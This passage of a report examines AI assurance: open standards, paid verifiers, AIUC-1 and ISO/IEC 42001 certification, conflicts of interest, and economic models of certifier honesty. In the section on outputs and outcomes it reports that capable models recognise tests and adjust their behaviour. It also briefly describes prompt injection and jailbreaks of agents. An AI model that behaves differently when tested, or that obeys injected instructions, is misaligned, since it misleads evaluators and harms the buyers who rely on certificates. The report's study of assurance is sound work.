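# Open Standards and Paid Verifiers in AI Assurance

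## Who does what when a standard is open and the checking is sold?

AI assurance is the work of checking whether an AI system, or the company that built it, is as safe and secure as the company claims, and telling outsiders the result. A growing part of this work follows a pattern much older than AI, in which one organisation publishes a standard, a set of requirements for a product or company, and private firms sell the checking. Trade officials call this conformity assessment, and in the United States it already covers children's products, radio transmitters and the Energy Star label. In AI, many of the requirements concern controls, which are safeguards or procedures such as logging what an AI agent does. The AI assurance trade is young, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market and put its gross value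 added at about £1.01 billion for 2024.

Seven jobs are involved when a standard is open and the checking is sold. The scheme owner writes the standard and sets the rules for certifying against it. An accreditor decides which firms are competent and impartial enough to do the checking. An auditor reviews the company's documents and records, a tester runs the product, and a certifier issues the certificate. A relying party, which may be a buyer, an insurer, an investor or a regulator, then acts on the certificate without seeing the evidence behind it. Someone also has to punish false certificates. Any outside firm or non-profit that audits, tests or certifies is called a verifier.

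One organisation can do several of these jobs. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, lists regulators, trade associations, purchasing agencies and even certifiers among the bodies that own schemes. In American workplace safety, the regulator, OSHA, sets the rules and audits the private laboratories that test and certify the products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent tests of children's products and backs them with civil and criminal penalties, import surveillance and recalls.

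### One certificate from start to finish

A hypothetical company called Larkfield sells an AI agent that handles refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and sends the money, usually with no employee involved. A large retailer wants the agent, and its procurement team asks for outside proof that the agent is secure, so Larkfield sets out to buy a certificate. It follows the process that Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Schellman sells audits against that standard.

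Larkfield first chooses what to certify. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows count. Larkfield could submit the agent as it runs for small shops, with a £50 refund limit, even though the retailer wants it with a £2,000 limit. Larkfield also picks its auditor from several that compete for the work, and pays the fee. This arrangement is called auditee-pays, or issuer-pays in credit rating.

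Next the scheme owner's staff review Larkfield's policies, technical documents and safeguards, tell the company what is missing and help it fill the gaps. Then they attack the agent with hostile inputs and watch for invented facts, leaked data, unsafe tool use and prompt injection, in which the agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a message. Suppose Larkfield pays the scheme owner for this work as well. The scheme owner has now seen the safeguards before and after they were fixed and holds the raw results of the attacks.

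The auditor's verdict comes last. According to Sensiba, another firm that sells these audits, the auditor's staff examine production code, configuration and logs. They write a report on whether Larkfield conforms, and the scheme owner issues the certificate. Schellman says the process takes four to eight weeks.

The retailer receives the certificate and perhaps a summary of the report, but not the code, the attack prompts or the logs. It did not pay for the check. Other outsiders may rely on the same certificate. Investors now ask for assurance evidence in due diligence and insurers weigh it in coverage decisions, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a statement from the British technology trade body techUK. Meanwhile, Larkfield keeps changing the agent. AIUC-1 includes a technical retest every quarter, but the certificate reflects only the annual audit,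 and Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest.

Suppose the certificate was wrong and a fraudster drains the refund account. According to a note in the international vocabulary, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* page reproduces, a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The retailer has a contract with Larkfield but not with the auditor. The scheme owner can withdraw the certificate, but a voluntary scheme cannot itself order recalls or impose criminal penalties, so any further remedy or penalty depends on contracts and general law.

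### What each check allows its author to state

Sellers of assurance use five words loosely that have fairly exact meanings.

| Activity | What it is | What its author can state | What its author cannot state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | Measurement of a system's properties, often by running it | How this version behaved on these tests | How it will behave on other inputs or after an update |
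| Audit | A systematic, documented examination of evidence against set requirements | How far the company met the requirements, on the evidence the auditor saw | Anything about matters outside the agreed scope |
| Certification | An independent body's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard | That the certified object met the standard | That it is safe in ways the standard leaves out |
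| Attestation | An accountant's signed report on claims for which management is responsible | Whether those claims hold up | Whether management made the claims a buyer needed |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition of a verifier's competence and impartiality | That the verifier is fit for this type of work | That any particular audit was a good one |

Carnahan and Phelps strictly separate testing from deciding whether the results meet a standard. A laboratory can report the pressure at which a pipe failed, but stating that the pipe meets the standard is a separate act that rests on a separate decision. A firm that advertises "independent testing" therefore hasn't told its customers whether anyone judged the results good enough.

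"Attestation" causes the most confusion. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use it for any formal statement that something meets its requirements, including a manufacturer's statement about its own product. Accountants use it more narrowly, and software buyers mostly encounter the accountants' meaning. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an American auditing standard, describes a certified public accountant's report on a subject, or on an assertion about it, for which another party is responsible. One example is the SOC 2 report, which software vendors give customers as evidence of their security. In the SOC 2 report for OneMeta, an AI company, management describes the system, selects the criteria, states the controls and identifies the risks. The auditor gives an opinion on that description and on whether the stated controls are well designed and work.

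An accountant's signed report can give very little assurance. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements* distinguishes an examination from a review, which gives only limited assurance, and from "agreed-upon procedures", which produce no opinion or conclusion.

Accreditation covers only the verifier. In 2025 UKAS, Britain's national accreditor, was watching certifiers at work in four countries before accrediting them for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on how an organisation manages AI. An accreditor need not be a national body, though. In the 2004 edition of the ISO vocabulary, an accreditor's authority generally came from government. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), also allows it to come from contracts, market acceptance or scheme owners. A company that writes a standard and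 accredits its own auditors, as the owner of AIUC-1 does, fits that definition.

Under the ISO definitions, a third party must be independent of the company and have no interest as a user of the product. A consultant who acts for the company and under its control counts as the first party, meaning the company itself. Neither definition mentions payment, so a verifier that depends on its clients' fees can still qualify as a third party.

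### A control that exists and a system that behaves

Suppose the standard requires a human to approve every refund above £200. The auditor finds the rule in Larkfield's policy, the setting in the code and approvals in the log, which together show that the control exists. Only someone who tries it will find out whether a customer can talk the agent into five refunds of £190 each. After a thousand attacks, a tester knows how often the agent gave way, but not whether anyone at Larkfield reads the alerts.

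Carnahan and Phelps describe a related choice that standards writers face, between design and performance standards. A design standard for a water pipe might require copper of a certain gauge. A performance standard would require the pipe to withstand a certain pressure, specify the test, and leave the material to the manufacturer. They prefer performance standards where possible. Performance standards are harder to apply to AI, because a model can change every few weeks and an adversary can reword a request until it works. AI also has few tests as settled as the pressure test, and the UK government warns that certifying assurance methods too early may imply a consensus that does not exist.

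ISO/IEC 42001 almost entirely covers a company's controls, so a company can properly earn a certificate and still sell an agent that misbehaves. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes how auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then assess how it operates. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

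Good test results also don't establish what happens to customers. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) distinguish outputs, such as refusal rates and benchmark scores under controlled conditions, from outcomes, the effects on people once a system is in use. They add that the most capable models increasingly recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, so a clean result may show only how a model acts when tested. They propose certification based on outcomes, but a verifier cannot measure outcomes before anyone has used the product, so a certificate issued at launch has to rest on controls and tests.

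### What "open" covers, and what stays closed

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, has called "open standards" "a feel-good term with no actual technical meaning". APNIC's *Openness in Internet standards necessary but insufficient* (2024) treats that as an overstatement but concedes that the confusion is real. In assurance, "open" can mean at least four things, and a standard can be open in one sense and closed in the others.

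- **Free to read.** The ISO vocabulary itself fails this test. PECB, a training and certification company, lists it at $120 to $150, and the copyright notice forbids anyone to post it online without permission.
- **Open to outside contributors.** Established standards bodies usually mean this one: open meetings, consensus and due process, as Krechmer's *Open Standards Requirements* recounts. ISO circulates drafts to its national members and needs approval from 75% of those voting, which gives outsiders a route in, though not a direct one.
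- **Free for any verifier to use.** The nearest equivalent in software is the freedom to implement a standard. The Open Source Initiative, in *Open Standards Requirements for Software*, asks for that freedom and leaves aside how people write the standard. In assurance, anyone may be able to download the requirements while only firms on the scheme owner's list may audit against them.
- **Published tests.** A buyer or a rival laboratory can repeat the test and compare results.

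Governments sometimes ask for several kinds of openness at once. For its own software purchases, the UK government's *Open Standards principles* call for collaboration among all interested parties, published decisions, free access and a royalty-free licence. Published conformity tests matter most to someone in the retailer's position, but Larkfield could tune its agent to pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models, calls for audit criteria to be protected against that kind of gaming.

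Some of the secrecy has a good reason. "Proprietary" means that one party owns something and decides who sees it. In AI assurance, that usually applies to the test sets, the verifier's tools, the evidence from the audited company and the full report. Verifiers compete on their tools. The evidence may contain trade secrets or reveal the system's weak points, and the UK government found that firms withhold it for commercial reasons and for fear of sharing too much. Brundage and colleagues accept that outsiders will often get a summary or a redacted version, while the full report goes to the company's board and executives and sometimes to a regulator. They are less satisfied with current practice, in which developers grant access under private contracts and have substantial influence over an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Under these arrangements, a buyer can't tell from an open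 standard how thorough an assessment was.

### Why divide the work this way?

Without a shared standard, every one of Larkfield's customers would write its own questionnaire and hire its own testers, and most could not do it well. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, a small sample but one drawn from people who evaluate companies professionally. In it, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likelier to succeed financially, while only 27% felt they had in-house expertise. They connect the problem to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so the careful seller cannot recover the cost of being careful. Disclosure alone does not fix this, because nobody has checked what a company publishes, and competitors and plaintiffs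 can use any weaknesses it reveals.

The argument for private, competing verifiers is mostly about capacity. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid relying entirely on governments for the technical expertise and agility needed, and they expect auditors who see several developers to spread good practice between them. Some of these authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, so they have a stake in the answer. Regulators with no such stake have made the same choice elsewhere. The Environmental Protection Agency relies on private certifiers for Energy Star. The Federal Communications Commission lets private bodies certify radio equipment, but requires them to retest samples and report every year. In both cases, a public agency oversees the private firms. An independent verification organisation, a private AI verifier that a government designates or licenses, would bring a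 similar arrangement to AI.

The basic worry about the split is that the retailer, which relied on a verifier because it could not judge the agent, cannot judge the verifier either. A thorough audit and a cursory one can produce identical certificates. Unless reputation or liability gives it a reason, Larkfield has little incentive to pay extra for the thorough one, and Akerlof's argument then applies to the verifiers. The UK government wrote in 2025 that the quality of AI assurance on sale was "currently unclear", and that none of the existing certifications of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. In June 2026 techUK still found no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

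Accreditation is the usual remedy, but it raises the same question about the accreditor. Accreditors have their own ISO standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditors declare their own compliance with it, although many also submit to peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies evaluate their competence.

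## Who writes the AI standards and who sells the certificates?

An AI company that wants outside proof of its safety and security can choose among several schemes. In some, the verifier examines how the company manages AI in general, while in others someone tests a particular product by attacking it. National accreditors check the verifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, whereas the company behind AIUC-1 checks that scheme's verifiers itself.

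| Scheme | Scheme owner | Openness of the text | Accreditor of the verifiers | Object of the check | Seller of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | For sale; national members vote on drafts | National accreditors, such as ANAB (US), UKAS (UK) and RvA (Netherlands) | An organisation's system for managing AI | Certification firms, including BSI, Schellman and Sensiba |
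| AI Controls Matrix and STAR registry | Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit | Free to read | None for a self-assessment; otherwise depends on the type of audit | An organisation's controls | Nobody for a self-assessment; otherwise audit firms |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up | Free to read, but only approved firms may audit | AIUC | One or more AI agents | AIUC for the tests and certificate; audit firms for the rest |
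| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US standards agency | Free to read | None | None; it is guidance | Nobody; it has no certificate |

### Certificates for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001 has the most conventional arrangement. ISO and IEC write the standard and sell the text, but they issue no certificates. Private certifiers issue those, and national accreditors check the certifiers. ANAB, an American accreditor, granted its first accreditation for this standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, which received its own in May 2025. The British certifier BSI holds three accreditations for it, from ANAB, UKAS and RvA, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

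Since 2025 these certifiers have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course* lists the requirements it adds for AI, which cover competence, impartiality, audit process and audit time. The audit time requirements matter because the easiest way to undercut a rival certifier is to send fewer people for fewer days. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, the rules also cover conflicts of interest, liability and financing. They make for a better audit of how Larkfield manages AI, but they don't require anyone to test its refund agent by attacking it.

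The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix, with guidance for auditors. It also runs STAR, a public registry where companies post assessments of their own security or the results of outside audits. Buyers have to check which kind a listing contains, since a self-assessment is only the company's word. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, an auditor asks whether a provider's audits cover training, validation, deployment and updates, whether a model's risks determine how often and how deeply the provider audits it, and whether the provider has a formal procedure for red teaming (simulated attacks to find weaknesses). The answers show whether a company tests its models this way, but not how well the models withstood the attacks.

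NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no certificate. NIST supplemented it with a profile for generative AI in 2024 and drafted another on AI and cybersecurity in 2025, but both are also guidance. A company can say that it follows the framework and a consultant can agree, but there is no scheme owner to withdraw the claim if it is false.

### How an agent earns an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with a standard for AI agents and a plan to sell insurance alongside it. The standard is short. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, and *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reported 51 requirements in August. AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The January update changed dozens of requirements and added a large block for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a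 guide by Mindgard, which sells security testing.

The requirements fall into six domains, and all six apply to Larkfield's refund agent. Data and privacy covers leaks, such as giving one shopper another shopper's address, and training on customer data without permission. Security covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to bypass its restrictions. Safety requires Larkfield to test for harmful outputs and have people review the ones its monitoring flags. Reliability covers invented refund policies and unauthorised tool calls. Accountability covers who owns the agent, who approves changes, what happens when it fails, and how Larkfield vets its own suppliers. The sixth domain, society, requires guardrails against using the agent for cyberattacks or threats to national security.

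That last domain caused the most argument. Rune Kvist, who leads AIUC, said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Underwriting Superintelligence* that most of the standard was "remarkably uncontroversial" among the more than 500 people the company met while drafting it. Buyers cared less about harms to society, which may not worry a bank or retailer deploying an agent. AIUC included them anyway because it reasoned that one bad incident can set back a whole industry.

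Stan probably overstates the evidence needed in reporting that every requirement calls for a written policy, a technical implementation, an operational process and quarterly attacks by a third party. Lenny Zeltser, the security executive who wrote *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls in the safety and society domains, where the categories depend on judgement. He advises buyers to ask what testing was done for those controls.

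The standard also sets less of a pass mark than the word "certificate" suggests. Kvist said that it "doesn't exactly specify what should be done" and is largely about disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer tolerate different risks. The full report lists the safeguards and the test results, and the buyer decides whether they are good enough. A retailer that asks Larkfield only for the certificate therefore doesn't see the information that AIUC expects buyers to judge.

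AIUC's staff usually run several rounds of tests. In the first, Kvist said, an agent can fail up to 25% of attacks of a certain kind. AIUC then helps the developer add filters and monitoring, after which the failure rate often drops by 90%. Out of a thousand such attacks on Larkfield's agent, 250 might succeed at first and 25 after the changes. These figures come from the company selling the service, and they don't measure how the agent would fare against an attacker who has studied the new filters. Kvist said that deciding when to stop testing is a judgement call, guided by what level of assurance people will pay for.

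The certificate lasts a year, provided the developer submits to the quarterly tests. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a failed test, and no grace period or deadline for repairs. This is a serious gap for a buyer in the middle of a contract. If Larkfield passed in January and failed in April, the retailer would have no rule for deciding whether the certificate was still valid.

The company seeking certification still chooses the scope, and Schellman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. A narrow certificate can easily be announced in broad terms. KPMG (2026) presented itself as the first Big Four accounting firm with an AIUC-1 certified "AI capability", but the certificate covers one platform, aIQ Capture. Zeltser tells buyers to look for the specific agent, tools, model versions and data flows in a report, because a report on "the agent"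 usually won't cover what they use. To address this, AIUC has been experimenting with a certificate for one deployment at one customer, tested with that customer's policies. Larkfield could then get its agent certified with the retailer's £2,000 refund limit. It would pay extra for this, and only if the retailer insisted.

Developers pay AIUC an annual fee, but there is no list price. Kvist called the interviewer's suggested range of five to six figures broadly correct and said the fee grows with the customer's size and the product's complexity. The amount of work developers must do varies even more. AIUC's largest customer at the time, with thousands of employees, needed a few hours from its security team, while a company of two or three people needed AIUC's help to put the required safeguards in place.

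At least seven companies hold or have held the certificate. Mindgard names ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, as the first, and AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki, adds UiPath and Intercom. Lovable is the first coding agent platform to be certified, KPMG the first of the Big Four, and Fieldguide the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, according to Bramwell's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). BlackLine became the first "agentic financial operations platform" in November 2026, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Companies evidently buy the certificate partly to advertise it, which is normal for a young scheme, so the public record consists mostly of announcements by companies that passed.

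In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the much larger American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, launched an offering that combines the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 checks, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

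### Who accredits the auditors, and who attacks the agent?

Published accounts disagree about who accredits AIUC-1 auditors. AI Era calls Schellman an "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor", which would mean that a national accreditor had examined its work on AIUC-1. Zeltser writes that AIUC itself accredits the auditors, and the auditors' own statements support this. In its joint announcement with AIUC, Schellman (2026) describes itself as ANAB-accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and as an "authorized auditor" of AIUC-1. Sensiba and BSI also mention ANAB only in connection with the ISO standard. All three firms sell audits against both standards, so a buyer can easily assume that the ISO accreditation also covers AIUC-1.

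AIUC's accreditation involves some checking. Sensiba has provisional status and will receive full accreditation after a witness audit, in which an assessor watches the firm's auditors at work. National accreditors use the same method. Unlike them, AIUC earns money when more companies get certified, and it needs auditors to certify them. It had one auditor in February 2026. Sensiba's announcement lists five besides Sensiba (Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind), and BSI now sells AIUC-1 audits too.

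According to the joint announcement, AIUC conducts the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the detailed report. BSI calls its own part the "Operational Controls Audit" and limits it to governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Mindgard's account differs from those of the firms that do the work, because it says the accredited auditor is responsible for performing the tests. The division of labour the firms describe is unusual. In a SOC 2 engagement, the accountant who examined the evidence signs the report, and in ISO/IEC 42001 the certifier both audits and certifies. Under AIUC-1, the independent firm checks the documents, code and logs, while AIUC, which owns the scheme, runs the attacks, the test that most distinguishes its certificate from the others.

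The standard creates some of the demand for AIUC's quarterly test. One requirement, D002, obliges companies to appoint independent third parties to check for invented outputs at least every three months, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles start-ups. A developer that buys the certificate gets this testing from AIUC, which also wrote the requirement.

The rules on preparing clients are also uneven. According to a consultant's AWS listing, AIUC-1's impartiality requirements forbid auditors to provide "preparatory and supporting services". Yet Schellman's role includes "certification guidance", and Sensiba tells customers that they will work with an accredited auditor throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps. Perhaps an auditor may point out a missing policy but not write it. AIUC goes further, since its team helps the customer close the gaps and then tests the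 result. It may test honestly, but an outside check would be better because AIUC also wrote the standard.

### What does AIUC lose when a certified agent fails?

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step, as both Zeltser and Mindgard report. A strict requirement may drive away applicants, a failed test may cost AIUC next year's fee, and AIUC cannot insure an agent without a certificate. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating, where having issuers pay for their own ratings contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

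AIUC's founders have a better answer to this than the usual appeal to professional integrity. Kvist points out that Moody's, one of the big rating agencies, lost trust when its ratings proved wrong but faced no direct financial penalty. AIUC sells insurance on the agents it certifies, so lax certificates should lead to claims that hurt AIUC. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance matters because it gives people a financial reason to make failures rarer. Certification also helps insurers, who have almost no history of losses from AI agents, because the results of the attacks let them estimate how often an agent fails and how badly. An insurer that relies on those estimates wants them to be accurate, whether or not they please the developer.

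Whether the answer works depends on how AIUC gets paid. Rajiv Dattani, AIUC's other co-founder, said in the same interview as Kvist that AIUC would be a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay the claims from their own capital and pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so AIUC would receive much less, or nothing, after large losses. Dattani said he preferred this to having "our own balance sheet". Mindgard describes the same arrangement in operation, with a commission on premiums and possibly a further commission that depends on results, and names Beazley as one of the insurers. Some coverage, such as Stan's statement that "the certifying body also underwrites the risk", gives the impression that AIUC bears the losses itself, but a company can underwrite a risk, in the sense of assessing and pricing it, without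 paying the claims. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that the policies cover losses of up to $50 million.

To use invented numbers, suppose Larkfield pays AIUC £80,000 a year for certification and buys a policy on which AIUC would earn £20,000 in commission. A fraudster then drains the refund account, and the insurer pays out £5 million. Under this arrangement, AIUC pays none of that claim. It loses at most its £20,000 commission on the policy and keeps the £80,000 fee. But one big claim could wipe out the insurer's profit on every policy it wrote through AIUC. With fifty customers like Larkfield, AIUC would then lose up to £1 million in commission and still keep £4 million in certification fees. Different numbers would change the balance between the commission it loses and the fees it keeps.

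Kvist would reply that the insurers would then refuse to work with AIUC and the company would go out of business. This is the strongest threat AIUC faces. Moody's also had its reputation at stake, but AIUC's reputation is with a few insurers who have lost money and have every reason to find out why. AIUC collects the fee for a certificate the same year, however, while the insurers' refusal may come later. Dattani recalled that when cyber insurance was new, insurers and customers spent years in court over what the policies covered.

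The bigger weakness is that the answer applies only to agents that someone insures. Mindgard treats the insurance as a separate product that companies may buy after they are certified. Dattani expects that almost every valuable use of AI will need outside testing, but that perhaps only the riskiest deployments will need insurance. For every certified agent without a policy, AIUC collects a fee without risking an insurance claim, which puts it in much the same position as a rating agency.

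Kvist cites UL, the American product-safety laboratory that insurers created when electrical fires were common, as an example of what AIUC wants to bring to AI. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that UL earned its authority because it answered to underwriters who paid for its mistakes. AIUC has the underwriters, but the developer pays for the tests. To reproduce the early UL, Beazley and the other insurers would have to hire the testers themselves. AIUC has more at stake than a rating agency and much less than an insurer. The size of its stake depends on the share of certified agents that carry its insurance.

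### AIUC's investors and advisers

AIUC raised $15 million in its first funding round. Nat Friedman's fund NFDG led it, and other investors included the venture firms Emergence and Terrain, former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Gallin, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*, 2025). Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kvist and Dattani for The Cognitive Revolution, also invested and said so on the programme. In September 2026, *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) put the money raised at $40 million, which may include the first round.

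Some of the companies that help shape the standard also buy certification under it. ElevenLabs contributed technical advice, became the first certified company and bought the first policy. Intercom was an early technical contributor and now holds a certificate. AIUC also consults buyers through a consortium of security chiefs, which grew from about 60 members in February 2026 to more than 250 by the time Sensiba joined the auditors. A standard written without advice from the people who build agents would probably be worse, because they know things about agents that nobody else does. But they also have an interest in requirements that their own products already meet.

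Anthropic's ties to AIUC matter most for what AIUC hopes to do next. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, an Anthropic co-founder has invested in AIUC, and Dattani said that Anthropic's deputy security chief was "deeply involved" in AIUC-1. So far the standard covers agents, which AIUC's customers mostly build on other companies' models. Dattani expects AIUC to write further standards for data centres and for the foundation models that agents run on, again by interviewing buyers and experts. Kvist described moving from insuring losses in the millions to insuring losses in the tens of billions. If AIUC expands this way, Anthropic will be an obvious customer, and its co-founder will have a stake in the company that decides whether Anthropic passes.

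## When does a paid verifier have reason to be honest?

Economists have studied the problem behind AIUC's fees for more than fifty years, mostly with used cars, bonds and accounts as examples. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described a market in which cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car ought to sell. But buyers cannot see quality, and owners sell only if the price is at least their car's quality. At a price of 1, the cars on sale range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, which buyers value at only 0.75. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of those cars leave the market and the average falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades.

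Akerlof counted lost trade among the costs of dishonesty, along with what cheated buyers lose. His remedies included guarantees, brand names, licences and diplomas. He added that certifiers must be credible, since employers discount a qualification from a school they distrust.

### A truthful certificate can be almost empty

Even a verifier that never lies may reveal very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, modelled a certifier that examines sellers who know their own quality and chooses how much to tell buyers. In this model, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, yet it can take a large share of the gains from trade.

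Suppose vendors' agents are worth between £0 and £100,000, and £50,000 on average. The certifier charges just under £50,000 and certifies everyone who pays. Buyers assume that a vendor without a certificate has the worst agent on the market, so almost every vendor has to pay. Buyers then offer £50,000 for any certified agent, and nearly all of that goes to the certifier. Celik and Strausz (2026) work through a similar case in *Informative Certification* and conclude that the certificate extracts money without creating any value.

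Real certificates are rarely that empty, but many are coarse. UL typically keeps its exact test results confidential and gives companies a pass/fail label, according to *Coarse Grades*. The paper also contrasts two American energy labels, the voluntary Energy Star, which shows only that an appliance met a standard, and the mandatory EnergyGuide, which gives the appliance's energy use and expected cost. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide.

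Lizzeri's sellers know how good their products are, but Larkfield doesn't fully know how its agent will respond to an attack. Celik and Strausz model this kind of seller. Their monopoly certifier can reveal what the seller already knows by offering certificates at different prices and letting buyers see which one the seller picks. It can also produce new evidence by testing. The certifier reveals everything the seller knows but tests too little, even though tests cost it nothing in the model. If it offered weak sellers an informative test, strong sellers would want that cheaper option too, and the certifier would have to cut its prices to keep them from taking it. In the paper's simplest example, it doesn't test at all. Attack tests provide the evidence the retailer most needs, so a profitable AI certifier may supply too little of it without being dishonest.

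Changing the fee structure does not necessarily make a verifier more honest. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators favoured flat fees, which a client pays whatever the result. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a certifier restricted to flat fees can earn just as much by making its certificates vaguer, so that weak and strong sellers share the same grade. This works only if the certifier controls what the certificate discloses, which is an argument for having someone else write the disclosure rules. Vagueness does reduce the risk of bribery, because nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier whose certificate reveals nothing (*Opacity and honest certification*, 2013).

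### A lenient pass now against lost business later

Now suppose the verifier finds that a client falls short of the standard, and can either report this or pass the client anyway. Let g be the extra profit from passing the client, such as fees the client would otherwise have taken elsewhere, hours of testing saved, or other work the client offers in return. Let V be the present value of the future profits the verifier would lose if outsiders found out, and let p be the chance that they do.

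An honest verifier keeps V. A lenient one gains g but keeps V only with probability 1 − p, so it can expect g + (1 − p)V. Honesty pays at least as well when V ≥ g + (1 − p)V, which simplifies to:

**g ≤ pV**

If a verifier would gain $2 million from leniency and stands to lose $50 million in future profits if exposed, the chance of exposure must be at least 4% for reputation alone to keep it honest. If only rare accidents expose leniency, that chance might be 0.5%. The verifier would then risk an expected loss of $250,000 to gain $2 million, and its future profits would have to be at least $400 million for reputation alone to keep it honest.

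Back-checks, in which someone independently repeats part of an audit, can remove the incentive to cheat. If they cover 10% of audits and catch half of the lenient passes they examine, p is 5% and the expected loss rises to $2.5 million, more than the verifier gains by cheating. The margin is thin, however. If back-checks caught only a third of those lenient passes, p would drop to 3.3% and the verifier would again gain by cheating.

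Delay also weakens the threat. If exposure comes five years after the audit and the verifier discounts future money at 10% a year, a loss of $50 million is worth about $31 million today, so p must reach 6.4%. Outsiders must also be able to distinguish leniency from bad luck. Let q be the chance that they punish a verifier that did its work properly, perhaps because a certified agent failed in a way no test could have predicted. The condition then becomes g ≤ (p − q)V. With p at 5% and q at 2%, the threat is worth only $1.5 million, which is again too little to make honesty the more profitable choice.

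Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, develops a full model of the same trade-off. A certifier meets a new producer in each period and can offer to sell it the top grade for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality when they use the product, so a false certificate is certain to be exposed, and after one they never believe the certifier again. The certifier stays honest if the largest bribe a producer would pay is no more than the certifier's discounted profits from all future work. This is the condition above with p at 100%.

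Strausz finds that honest certification may require a higher fee than a monopolist would choose. If the best product is worth £100,000, inspection is free and the certifier keeps the full value of any bribe, the most profitable fee is £25,000, while the fee that best protects honesty is about £29,000. At the higher fee, some fairly good producers stop seeking certification. Buyers therefore pay more for uncertified products, so a bad producer gains less by bribing the certifier.

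A certifier also has more reason to be honest when it has more clients, because each one adds to the future business it could lose but not to the bribe it can collect from any one producer. A single certifier serving the whole market can therefore stay honest at a lower fee than several certifiers sharing it, and in the model, price competition leaves only one. The same logic explains why producers hire outside certifiers instead of each trying to build its own reputation for honesty, because a certifier that cheats risks losing the business of many producers at once.

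After the accounting firm Andersen approved false accounts at Enron, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting. Strausz warns that this may weaken honesty, because an auditor without consulting income has less to lose. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that dishonesty is certain to be exposed. Consulting was also the alleged means by which Enron rewarded Andersen, so the separation reduces the gain from dishonesty (g) as well as the loss if exposed (V). If the probability of exposure (p) is only 5%, lowering V by $10 million reduces the expected loss by just $500,000, and the separation helps as long as it lowers g by more than that. Separating the two businesses therefore looks worthwhile when exposure is rare.

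### What changes with four large clients?

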